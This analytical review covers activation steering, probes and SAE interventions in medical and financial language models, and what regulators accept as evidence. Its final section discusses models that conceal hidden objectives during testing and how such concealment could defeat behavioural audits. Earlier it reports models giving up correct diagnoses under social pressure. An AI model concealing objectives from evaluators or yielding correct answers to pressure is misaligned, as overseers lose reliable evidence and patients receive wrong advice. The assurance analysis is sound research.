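Of the five settings tested on Steerling, zero worked best, even though switching hazard concepts off should make hazards harder to detect. Intervening on random concepts worked about as well. Chance may explain both results, because the researchers sampled Steerling's baseline replies at random from the model's probabilities, so the same case could get a different answer on a second run. Suppose every hazard had a 36% chance of detection on each run. A second run of the unaltered model would then detect 36% of the hazards it had missed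 and miss 64% of those it had detected. The random control had similar rates, detecting 31% of the missed hazards and missing 62% of the detected ones, so the interventions may have done little more than run the model again.

The SAE edit changed none of the model's replies. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for it. Even then, zero changes would be surprising, because the method replaced each activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which alone would normally alter a few replies. A bug that kept the edit from reaching the output would also produce this result. The researchers could have ruled this out by clamping a feature at an extreme value and checking that the text broke down, but they report no such test.

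The SAE was also weak. The researchers trained it on 62,662 activations from the same 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its features were active at each token, so it did not break each activation into just a few of them.

### The best result

At a strength of 10, the layer 23 direction led Qwen to detect 19 hazards it had previously missed and to miss 4 it had previously detected. Qwen then detected 65 + 19 − 4 = 80 of the 144 hazards, which raised its sensitivity from 45% to 56% but left 64 undetected. If the 23 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. The researchers tried five strengths, which makes a lucky result somewhat more likely, but chance alone is not a convincing explanation.

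They could not run the random control at this strength because they had used up their four hours of computing time. At a strength of 5, the random direction corrected 3 hazards and lost 9, a net loss of 6, while the tested direction had a net gain of 10. The tested direction therefore seems to have an effect that a random one does not.

However, the researchers tested the direction on the same 144 hazards they had used to build it, so it might do worse on new patients. In the Steerling experiment, they had guarded against this by leaving each case out when they chose the concepts for it.

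The scoring causes another problem. If the refined search kept all the original detections, Qwen had given suitable advice in different words for about 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards. The direction could then partly represent the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", and some of the 19 corrections could be changes of wording. Basu and colleagues reply that the scoring cannot bias the comparison because it treats steered and unsteered replies alike, but that is true only if steering doesn't change the wording of the advice.

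The most important result missing from the paper is how many of the 256 benign cases the steered model flagged. Any change that makes a model more inclined to flag cases will raise its sensitivity. For example, flagging a random 19% of the cases Qwen had not flagged would catch 15 of the 79 missed hazards, the same net gain as steering, and add about 41 false alarms to the existing 40. Steering is useful only if it adds fewer false alarms than this, and the published figures don't show whether it does.

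The experiment's design may have made steering look less effective than it is. The steering direction had length 1, so a strength of 1 added a vector of length 1 to the activations. The paper does not give the length of Qwen's activations, but in RadVLM, a medical model from the same family, they are between 31 and 128 units long at the layers researchers steered. If Qwen is similar, a strength of 1 changed the activations by only about 1% to 3% of their length, and the lack of any net gain at that strength is little evidence against steering.

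The researchers also steered only at the last token, whereas the probe had read the average over all tokens in the case. An edit at the end of a message may not have access to information spread across it. The logit lens has a similar limit. At the last token of the prompt, it shows predictions for the first word of the reply, which would rarely be a word such as "emergency". The fact that such words never came near the top of Qwen's predictions is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that Qwen does not process hazard through word predictions.

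The experiment therefore shows that four particular attempts at correction failed or mostly failed in two small models. Basu and colleagues suggest that steering of this kind has fundamental limitations, but two models and one task are weak evidence for that. They also propose using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. This would not require the model to act on what its activations contain, but the developer would have to show that the probe works on new messages from a single source.

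### Steering chest X-ray reports

Steering SAE features changed the clinical output of three models that write reports on chest X-rays. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, trained SAEs at several layers of each model. At each layer they steered, they switched off about 500 candidate features one at a time and measured how the number of errors in 100 reports changed. In the final system, they set a feature to zero if removing it had reduced errors and doubled it if removing it had increased them.

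The researchers selected features by their effects rather than their meaning, so doubts about the features' labels matter little here. The search also showed that single features have mixed effects. Removing feature 1925 at layer 16 of RadVLM, the study's main model, added 0.37 missing findings per report but prevented 0.08 location errors.

The researchers fixed the settings on separate data and then tested once on 3,314 X-rays. A combination of four automatic quality scores rose in all three models, by 5% to 17% of its starting value. The counts of clinically significant errors in RadVLM's reports are less reassuring:

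| Type of error | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| Comparison with earlier scans | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The quality score rose even though the reports contained more errors. The reason lies in the formula for GREEN, the score with the largest weight in the combination:

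GREEN = M / (M + E)

The score is M/(M + E), where M is the number of findings that match the radiologist's report and E is the number of significant errors. A report with two matches, two missing findings and one false finding scores 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report scores 3/(3 + 4), or 43%, although it now has four errors instead of three. The score rises because the recovered finding both adds a match and removes an error.

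Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but argue that missing a collapsed lung is worse than adding a redundant remark about a normal heart, and that many of the additions are template phrases. They may be right, but the automatic judge classed these errors as significant, and a false report of a collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary procedure. Radiologists would have to read a sample of the 1,112 extra false findings before anyone could call the steered model safer.

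On another collection of X-rays, with the same features and settings, missing findings fell by 850 and total errors fell by 713. The score improved again, but total errors had risen on the earlier collection. A hospital could not infer from either result how its own error count would change.

A developer also could not reuse the search for another model. The features worth strengthening affected similar types of error in all three models, but the harmful features overlapped much less. The main comparison is with the unsteered model rather than with random features, but this matters less than the error counts when judging a repair.

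### Keeping a diagnosis under pressure

A clinical assistant may also have to defend a correct answer. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked nine models medical questions and then, without offering new evidence, pressed them for three turns to abandon their correct answers. The pressure was repeated doubt, disagreement from a senior doctor, a plausible but false physiological argument, or a warning that another answer would be safer.

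GPT-4o answered 98% of the questions correctly at first, but kept only 42% of its correct answers through all three turns. When a supposed chief of medicine disagreed, it gave up 96% of its correct answers. An assistant could therefore pass a single-message test, like the one Basu and colleagues used, and still fail when a patient or colleague argues with it.

The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on conversations in which correct answers withstood pressure. They then asked whether a single direction could produce the same firmness in the original model. To build it, they took 10 cases in which the original model gave in and the fine-tuned one did not, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the end of the user's message. They added this direction at layer 12 of the original model and tested it on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

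| Version of the model | Correct answers that survived |
|---|---|
| Original | 0% |
| With an instruction to rely on evidence | 5.6% |
| With the direction added | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 99.8% |

Steering worked better than the instruction but had only a quarter of the effect of fine-tuning. It was weakest when the pressure appealed to safety, where the model kept 8.6% of its correct answers. Directions built from 10 cases and from 60 had cosine similarities above 0.99, so more cases would hardly have changed the direction. The paper includes no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear whether any strong disturbance would have made the model less compliant.

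Xiao and colleagues present the experiment as a test of what fine-tuning had changed, not as a fix for the model. The result suggests that the direction contributes to the model's firmness, but the direction could represent reluctance to change any answer rather than confidence in medical evidence.

One of their other tests gives some reason for this worry. When they offered valid evidence against a wrong answer, the fine-tuned model accepted the correction only 60% of the time, compared with 98% for a model that was trained by another method and resisted pressure less well. They report this test only for trained models, not the steered one. A triage developer would need results for both, because an assistant that ignores new evidence, such as a nurse adding that the patient takes blood thinners, is dangerous.

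### Removing artifacts during training

A developer can intervene while training a model instead of steering the finished one. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, did this with models that read discharge notes from intensive care and predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. Such models can pick up on templates, separators and other features of the paperwork, which may correlate with death at one hospital but not at another.

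The researchers trained SAEs on the model's activations, using about 410 million tokens of clinical notes. A language model then labelled each feature three times, based on the ten passages where the feature was most active. If all three labels described a formatting or anonymisation artifact with no bearing on mortality, the researchers subtracted the feature. They kept the earlier layers fixed and trained the later ones with the subtraction in place, so the later layers had to learn to predict without those features. The model they tested is the same one a hospital would use.

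As a control, they also blocked an equal number of features related to mortality. This made predictions worse, while blocking artifact features improved them, so the improvement did not come simply from removing part of the activations.

Overall gains were uneven across the eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning in the main results, which covered two models, two layers and two kinds of SAE. AUROC improved significantly in four of them. Only about 4% of the patients died, and the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure better suited to such rare outcomes, did not improve significantly in any comparison. The clearest benefit was in calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual death rates, which improved in seven.

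In one case, deleting visible artifacts from the notes worked nearly as well as the more complex method of suppressing features inside the model. For ClinicalBERT, an older language model for medical text, deletion raised AUROC from 83.2% to 85.5%, and suppressing features at layer 11 raised it to 85.8%. Deletion was less consistent across other models and layers, but a safety case that relies on feature suppression should still include this comparison.

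The labels need checking too. The paper labels feature 6730 "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and counts it among the clinically plausible reasons for predicting death. But the example text for this feature mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which looks like the standard list of warning signs given to patients when they leave hospital. If so, the feature represents boilerplate and was mislabelled. Mu and Chen acknowledge that clinicians have not validated the labels.

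They also tested the models on an older set of notes, where the results were mostly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Removing artifacts is meant to help a model at a different hospital, but these notes came from the same one.

### Risk preferences in financial models

Experiments as detailed as these are hard to find for lending, fraud detection or financial advice. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) explain the theory of interpretability to a financial audience and illustrate it with experiments on trading, sentiment analysis, bias and hallucination. They say the sector has not yet widely adopted these methods.

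*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) compares prompting a model with "You are a highly risk-averse investor" to steering it by strengthening an SAE feature for risk aversion. Steering changed risk aversion smoothly and disturbed the other measured features much less than the prompt, which changed many unrelated ones. This helps economists who want to vary one trait of a simulated investor at a time. But a bank would still have to measure the model's behaviour, because a small change in the other features could cause a large change in behaviour.

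*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a behavioural measure called the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum that someone values as much as a gamble. A 50% chance of 100 dollars is worth 50 dollars on average, so someone who values it at 40 dollars is risk-averse and someone who values it at 60 is risk-seeking. One of the paper's steering directions comes from the difference between words associated with risk and words associated with safety.

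A change in the certainty equivalent would show that steering affects choices between gambles, but financial advice also requires matching the amount of caution to the customer. Suppose an adviser model recommends 80% shares to a 30-year-old and 50% to a pensioner who needs the money next year. Steering towards caution might lower both figures by 20 points. The advice to the pensioner would improve, but the younger customer might have too little in shares for a pension 35 years away. A developer would need to check each recommendation against the customer's circumstances.

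*Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of financial tasks, found a gap similar to the one in the triage experiment, although it only read activations and did not change them. It selected 24 SAE features that respond to statements about risk and tracked them through long financial documents. Where the model read the relevant fact, the features were about 30 to 60 times as active as in neutral documents. At the point of decision, they no longer distinguished documents containing the fact from neutral ones, even at lengths where the fact still affected the model's behaviour. The information must have reached the decision in a form these features did not capture, so a monitor that watched them only at that point would have missed it.

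A bank can also control a model from outside. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on invented banking cases. In one condition, the model read a written policy and applied it itself. In the other, fixed rules decided clear cases, for instance by declining a high-risk customer under sanctions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 91% with the fixed rules. Part of this gain was built in, because the correct answers also came from rules about the same variables. Still, anyone who wants to enforce a lending rule by steering should show that steering does better than a few lines of ordinary code.

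### What a lending experiment would have to measure

The nearest tested case is in hiring. Karvonen and Marks reported in 2025 that removing demographic directions from models' activations reduced bias in hiring decisions. The bank that worries about recent immigrants could try the same with its loan assistant, using pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's immigration status. It should count the pairs that the assistant treats differently as well as the average difference between groups. Invented results for 1,000 pairs show why:

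| Outcome | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant refuses only the immigrant | 50 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Assistant refuses only the other applicant | 10 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Difference in refusal rates | 4 points | 0 points |

The average difference has disappeared, but the assistant still treats the two members of 60 pairs unequally. It may now be less biased against immigrants but treat everyone more erratically.

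The pairs also don't measure whether the decisions are good, since an assistant that refuses every applicant treats both applicants in each pair alike. The bank needs a reference for the correct decision, which is harder to get than in medicine. Repayment records exist only for people who received a loan, so they cannot show which refusals were mistakes. Experienced loan officers could judge a sample of applications independently, as the physicians did for the triage cases. The bank could then report how many wrong refusals the intervention corrected, how many correct approvals it lost, and how many bad loans it added. The last figure corresponds to the benign cases missing from the triage study.

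Other details in an application, such as a short credit history or a foreign degree, can also indicate immigration status, so the test should include pairs that differ in these details too. Some of these details are legitimate grounds for caution, and the bank would have to decide which ones before seeing the results. It should also compare the intervention with random directions that disturb the model equally, and with the simplest alternative, deleting any mention of immigration status before the assistant reads the application.

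Fraud detection needs a different emphasis because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent. An intervention that catches 70 frauds instead of 60, but raises false alarms from 0.5% to 1% of honest payments, would block about 500 more honest payments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the sums involved and how quickly the bank can release wrongly blocked payments, so the experiment would have to record both.

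## What medical and financial regulators ask for as evidence

The general practice with the triage assistant and the bank with the loan assistant answer to different regulators, who ask for different kinds of evidence. Of the rules below that could apply to either product, only England's clinical safety standards require a safety case. The others require test results, risk analyses and technical documents, which a developer can submit without a single argument connecting them. These rules neither require nor forbid experiments on a model's activations.

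### England's clinical safety standards

England has two standards for the clinical risks of health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals, practices and care providers that use their systems. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers have to manage clinical risk, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0129 defines the main document, the Clinical Safety Case Report, in nearly the same words the Ministry of Defence uses to define a safety case. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), a commentary by the consultancy Safehand, quotes the rule that the manufacturer must make each report available to the organisation that receives the system.

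For the triage assistant, the manufacturer's report would cover hazards such as an emergency that waits until the next morning, the measures that reduce each one, and the evidence that they work. The practice would write a separate report about its own setting. Under context C1 of the triage argument, a nurse reads escalated messages at once, and only the practice can show that this happens even on busy days.

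The current versions of the two standards date from 2018. Under the statute, health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to comply. But NHS guidance calls DCB0129 mandatory wherever it applies, even for a manufacturer that has already followed ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Parliament has since allowed new standards to require compliance, from July 2025, and to bind IT providers, from February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these powers.

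It also accepts that the present versions do not deal adequately with AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 identified gaps that included AI governance. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the notice on NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018). Until a revision appears, a manufacturer can put an intervention result in its safety case report if its clinical safety officer accepts the argument. As a clinician, the officer can judge whether the contrast pairs describe real emergencies, but will probably need help judging the choice of layer or control directions.

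### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for safety cases for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. It received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps between 2005 and 2009. Under its guidance, finalized in 2014, manufacturers should submit an assurance case that links each hazard, such as an overdose or a failed alarm, to the evidence that the design controls it. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to demonstrate safety another way.

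The FDA has not made the same request for AI software in general. In January 2025 it published a 67-page draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers risks, data and the user interface throughout a product's life and gives examples of the documents to submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The draft was still not final in October 2026. The agency had made it a top priority for the coming year, along with a first draft on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

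A triage assistant based on a language model would have little precedent to follow, since MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices in August. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency recognises that methods for evaluating software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit them. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions to the public and stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. One group of questions concerns a "competency-based" approach to evaluating devices before sale. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes an approach that would use evidence from benchmarks and then from clinical confirmation,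 both of which are behavioural.

### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which the agency examines real products with their developers to find where existing rules fail. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products chosen from 51 applications. The report's recommendations are not binding but may influence future rules.

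Several of the report's five main insights affect how a developer could use evidence from a model's internals, though none is about such evidence. The MHRA found that controlled tests do not reproduce real-world performance well enough, so developers should plan monitoring from the start. This also applies to intervention experiments done before release, which are controlled tests. The agency also found that products based on language models may take on functions beyond their intended purpose if they lack active guardrails. One of the seven products, TORTUS, turns speech into written notes, and the question was when it starts to influence clinical decisions. A triage assistant that begins to suggest treatments would raise the same problem. Its developer might use steering to suppress the suggestions, but would then have to show that the suppression keeps working in daily use.

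A change can be statistically significant without being clinically important, and vice versa. Suppose an update raises the share of routine messages that the assistant escalates from 10% to 10.4%. With 100,000 messages before and after, chance is an unlikely explanation, but a practice that receives 100 routine messages a day would hardly notice. Now suppose the share of emergencies escalated falls from 90% to 85%, measured on 100 emergencies before and 100 after. Chance could easily produce that difference, but if it is real, five more emergencies in every hundred wait until morning. The MHRA therefore wants thresholds that are clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. The limits in goal G5 should meet both conditions.

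### Model risk in banks

For 15 years, the main US guidance on this subject was SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter about the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators, replaced it in April. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The joint guidance is mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

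Under this guidance, a bank validates a model by assessing whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. When the theory behind a model's design is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models as more practical alternatives. Of the official texts discussed here, this one most clearly leaves room for internal evidence. A bank could read "interpretability measures" as including steering experiments, or as covering only simpler methods that rank inputs by their influence on a decision.

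However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are new and changing quickly. The loan assistant writes recommendations, so the guidance doesn't cover it. The guidance would probably cover a fraud detector built from a language model if the detector only produces a score. The US guidance therefore allows interpretability evidence for non-generative models, but most steering research concerns models that generate text.

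The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, who inspect banks. It covers what the agency calls "super intelligence", including generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes 16 components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Banks should consider testing their controls, keeping records that let them reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and preparing to suspend the system. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the ability to explain or trace outputs among the factors examiners may consider when assessing risk. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may"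 or "could" do. An examiner might accept an intervention result as part of an explanation, but a bank cannot assume so.

Consumer law is stricter about explanations. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders have to give rejected applicants specific reasons, and these must describe factors the lender actually considered. If the bank relies on its assistant's recommendation and tells an applicant that the reason was debt, it is claiming that debt caused the recommendation. Steering could help test that claim. The bank could also test it much more simply, without access to activations, by submitting the same application with a lower debt figure and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

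In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, sets out expectations for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes loan recommendations can fall within it. Banks have to classify their models by risk, validate them independently and limit the use of those with known weaknesses. When a bank rates the complexity of a model that uses newer technology, it may consider interpretability as one factor. A model that nobody can interpret may therefore receive closer scrutiny, but the PRA does not require banks to run experiments on a model's internals.

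### A proposal for financial language models

Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, set out in July how financial institutions could validate language-model systems. They work at Prometeia, a company that validates such systems, and their paper is a position statement based on that experience, without an experiment to test it. They argue that a high benchmark score says little about a deployed product, which may also search documents, call other software and pass difficult cases to staff. They divide the evidence into five parts:

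- Data: whether test data and searchable documents are accurate, relevant and safe to use.
- Model design: whether the chosen model, prompts and search method suit the task.
- Performance: whether the answers are correct, complete and based on the right documents, with the worst failures reported separately.
- Use and governance: whether people supervise the system and handle doubtful cases properly.
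- IT architecture and implementation: whether the system works reliably and securely in production.

The results go into a package that supports approval, conditional approval or rejection. The package resembles a safety case, but the paper does not require an explicit argument from the evidence to the decision.

Payzun and colleagues use two terms in ways that could mislead interpretability researchers. The "white-box" evaluation they recommend means reading the system's logs and intermediate outputs, for example to see which tool it called and with what parameters. Their "ablation" means running the application with a different model, prompt or tool to find the cause of a fault. Neither requires access to activations. A bank that reports white-box ablation results should therefore state exactly what it removed.

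### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. AI-based medical devices are also high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale, as it must for much diagnostic software. The Act separately lists systems that triage emergency patients, so the triage assistant might qualify as high-risk on either ground.

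The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Most of them fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and markets or uses it under its own name. Four articles matter most for evidence:

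- Article 9 requires a risk management process for the system's whole life. The provider has to identify known and foreseeable risks and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.
- Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions have to state the system's accuracy and its limitations.
- Article 14 requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.
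- Article 15 requires suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life.

Test results are the natural evidence for Articles 9 and 15. Interventions fit best under Article 9, where they can be used to look for risks. If adding the "recent immigrant" vector changes the loan assistant's recommendations, the bank has found a possible risk that it should investigate with real applications. Unchanged recommendations would be much weaker evidence, for the reasons given earlier. For Articles 13 and 14, the provider has to show that loan officers or nurses can understand and override the system. A trial with those people would be more direct evidence than any experiment on activations.

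The instruments compare as follows:

| Instrument | Main evidence | Evidence from inside the model | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0129 | Safety case report on the product | Unmentioned | Manufacturer |
| DCB0160 | Safety case report on its use | Unmentioned | Health or care organisation |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Risk, data and performance documents | Not required | Manufacturer |
| US model risk guidance | Validation and monitoring | Allowed, but generative AI is out of scope | Bank |
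| OCC framework | Controls, tests and records | No method required | Bank |
| PRA SS1/23 | Independent validation | Interpretability may affect the risk rating | Bank |
| Five-part proposal | Validation package | Logs and traces; activations unmentioned | Financial institution |
| EU AI Act | Tests and technical documents | No method required | Provider |

### When the model is behind a query interface

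In nearly every row of the table, the organisation that has to produce the evidence may not have access to the model's activations. The triage assistant might involve a developer that trains the language model, a manufacturer that builds the product on it, and the practice. If the manufacturer rents the model through a query interface, neither it nor the practice can run the experiments, but both still have to write their safety case reports.

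RAPS reports that the FDA's discussion paper lists limited visibility into other companies' models among the risks of generative AI devices. The paper raises the idea of a master file, in which a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. A developer could use such a file to submit results of internal experiments. But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. A steering result from the bare model might not hold once the manufacturer adds its own instructions.

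Banks are in a similar position. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but expects banks to understand and validate the models they buy, if necessary with outside help. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking detailed questions about banks' AI vendors. Regulators have also proposed more flexible guidance on outside suppliers. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* says the proposal would let a bank accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or there are few alternatives. A bank could use this to justify not looking inside a model that drafts internal memos, but that would be harder to defend for one used in lending decisions.

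The AI Act gives customers more to negotiate with. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This gives a bank a reason to ask about reading activations before it signs, but doesn't entitle it to do so, because the parties might agree that test results and documents are enough.

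If the developer is willing to help, the practice could supply 200 emergency messages and 200 routine ones, with names and other identifying details removed, and the manufacturer could supply its instructions to the model. The developer would run the assistant on these messages unaltered, then with the hazard direction added, and then with it removed. It should return the outcome for every message as well as the totals, so that the practice's clinicians can read the messages on which steering worsened the outcome.

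The practice can't check the steered results, but it can check the unsteered ones by sending the same messages through the ordinary interface. Suppose the developer reports that the unsteered assistant escalated 180 of the 200 emergencies, but the practice finds that it escalates only 150. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer probably tested another version of the model or set it up differently, so its steering results may not apply to the practice's product.

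Without such help, the practice or bank could switch to a model whose weights it can download. It would then need staff who can run the experiments, and the model might be less capable. Otherwise it should drop the claims that depend on the model's internals. In the triage argument, it would remove goal G2 and support G1 with behavioural tests alone. The safety case would then lose the support that J1 was meant to provide for untested wordings, so it would need more varied test messages or a narrower claim.

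### When a steering vector is part of the product

Change control is the procedure by which a manufacturer reviews, tests and records a change before releasing it. A laboratory experiment does not trigger change control because it leaves the product unchanged, but shipping the product with a steering vector does. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the vector fits in a file of about 16 kilobytes, but it can change the assistant's behavior so much that tests of the unsteered version are poor evidence of how the steered one behaves.

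Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a new model, prompt or guardrail as a controlled change. The institution then repeats its tests on cases the system has handled correctly, known failures and high-risk scenarios. A steering vector used as a safeguard counts as a guardrail. The release record should identify the model's weights, the vector, the layer, the token positions and the steering strength, because changing any of these can change the assistant's behaviour. In Goal Structuring Notation, this list would be a context element attached to every goal about the steered assistant.

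An organisation that modifies a system may become responsible for it. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* applies to organisations that modify IT systems as well as those that develop them. Under the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A hospital whose IT team adds its own vector to a purchased triage product could therefore become legally responsible for the whole system.

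The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how manufacturers can prepare for some changes in advance. According to Knobbe Martens's summary, such a plan sets out which modifications the manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission each time. The AI Act similarly exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, and the MHRA's report recommends that the UK develop guidance on these plans.

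For the triage assistant, the plan could allow the manufacturer to replace the hazard direction whenever the language model changes. It would fix the contrast pairs, the method and the highest permitted relative strength. It would also require new test messages, of which the assistant must escalate at least 180 of 200 emergencies and at most 30 of 200 routine messages. Suppose the manufacturer has reduced the steering strength to meet these limits, and the developer then updates the model:

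| Version tested | Emergencies escalated | Routine messages escalated | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, reduced strength | 186 of 200 | 28 of 200 | Yes |
| New model, old direction | 181 of 200 | 52 of 200 | No |
| New model, rebuilt direction | 187 of 200 | 27 of 200 | Yes |
| New model, no steering | 188 of 200 | 19 of 200 | Yes |

In this invented example, keeping the old direction would break the limit on routine messages, and rebuilding it fixes that. But the updated model does at least as well without steering, so the direction is no longer needed. A manufacturer that tested only the first three versions would miss this and probably release the third. The plan should therefore require a test without steering after every update and list removing the direction as a permitted change.

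## Whether auditors should accept evidence from inside the model

Because the rules leave the matter open, an auditor who receives a steering result has to decide how much weight to give it. That depends largely on the claim it is meant to support. Anyone with enough messages can test whether an assistant escalates 90% of emergencies, but testing whether the underlying model has a concealed objective is much harder.

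### Claims that behaviour cannot settle

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) accept behavioural tests as evidence for bounded claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a particular ability, but not for latent absence claims, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objective. They argue that an auditor cannot verify latent absence claims from a test record, because a model that conceals an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.

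Bayes' rule shows how far this argument reaches:

odds of a hidden objective after the test = odds before × P(clean record | hidden objective) / P(clean record | no hidden objective)

If both kinds of model always produce a clean record, the ratio is 1 and the test changes nothing. But suppose a model with a hidden objective slips in 1% of scenarios, independently each time. It would get through 300 scenarios without a slip only about 5% of the time, so a clean record would lower an initial suspicion of 10% to about 0.5%. The argument therefore holds fully only if the model conceals its objective nearly perfectly. That could happen if the model recognises a whole family of tests, because its slips would then not be independent.

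Seth and Sankarapu do not think interpretability can close this gap yet. They were more confident a year earlier, when *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposed interpretability as the technical basis for audits, certification and insurance. Even that paper warned of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny.

Seth and Sankarapu's claim that governments now demand proof of hidden properties is weaker than their argument about evidence. They base the claim on a review of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, but checked only four against the original text. In several cases, they infer the hidden property from the law's purpose. They acknowledge that many regulators may deliberately ask for a well-documented process because they know that proof is unattainable.

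### The proposed pilot

Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier would reproduce internal evidence before a model's release. It has six elements:

1. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C". The verifier must be able to check Φ on examples that the verifier controls. The paper's example is refusing detailed help with making biological weapons.
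2. The developer supplies three results in addition to ordinary refusal rates. A linear probe predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour. A patching experiment identifies components whose removal pushes refusals below a threshold. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe direction or the components emerged during that training.
3. The verifier or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95 on scenarios involving concealment, removal has to change refusals by at least 1.5 standard deviations (1.5σ), and the before-and-after difference has to be positive. The developer and verifier can agree on stricter limits but not on looser ones.
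4. The verifier reruns the developer's code in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights and training data sealed.
5. Both sides agree on a computing budget beforehand, for example one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome even if the results do not reproduce.

Current enclaves can handle probes and smaller patching experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but they cannot yet run full patching on models with 405 billion weights or more. The comparison before and after training also requires the original base model, which developers may not want to share. The pilot would therefore start with models smaller than the ones that cause the most concern about hidden objectives.

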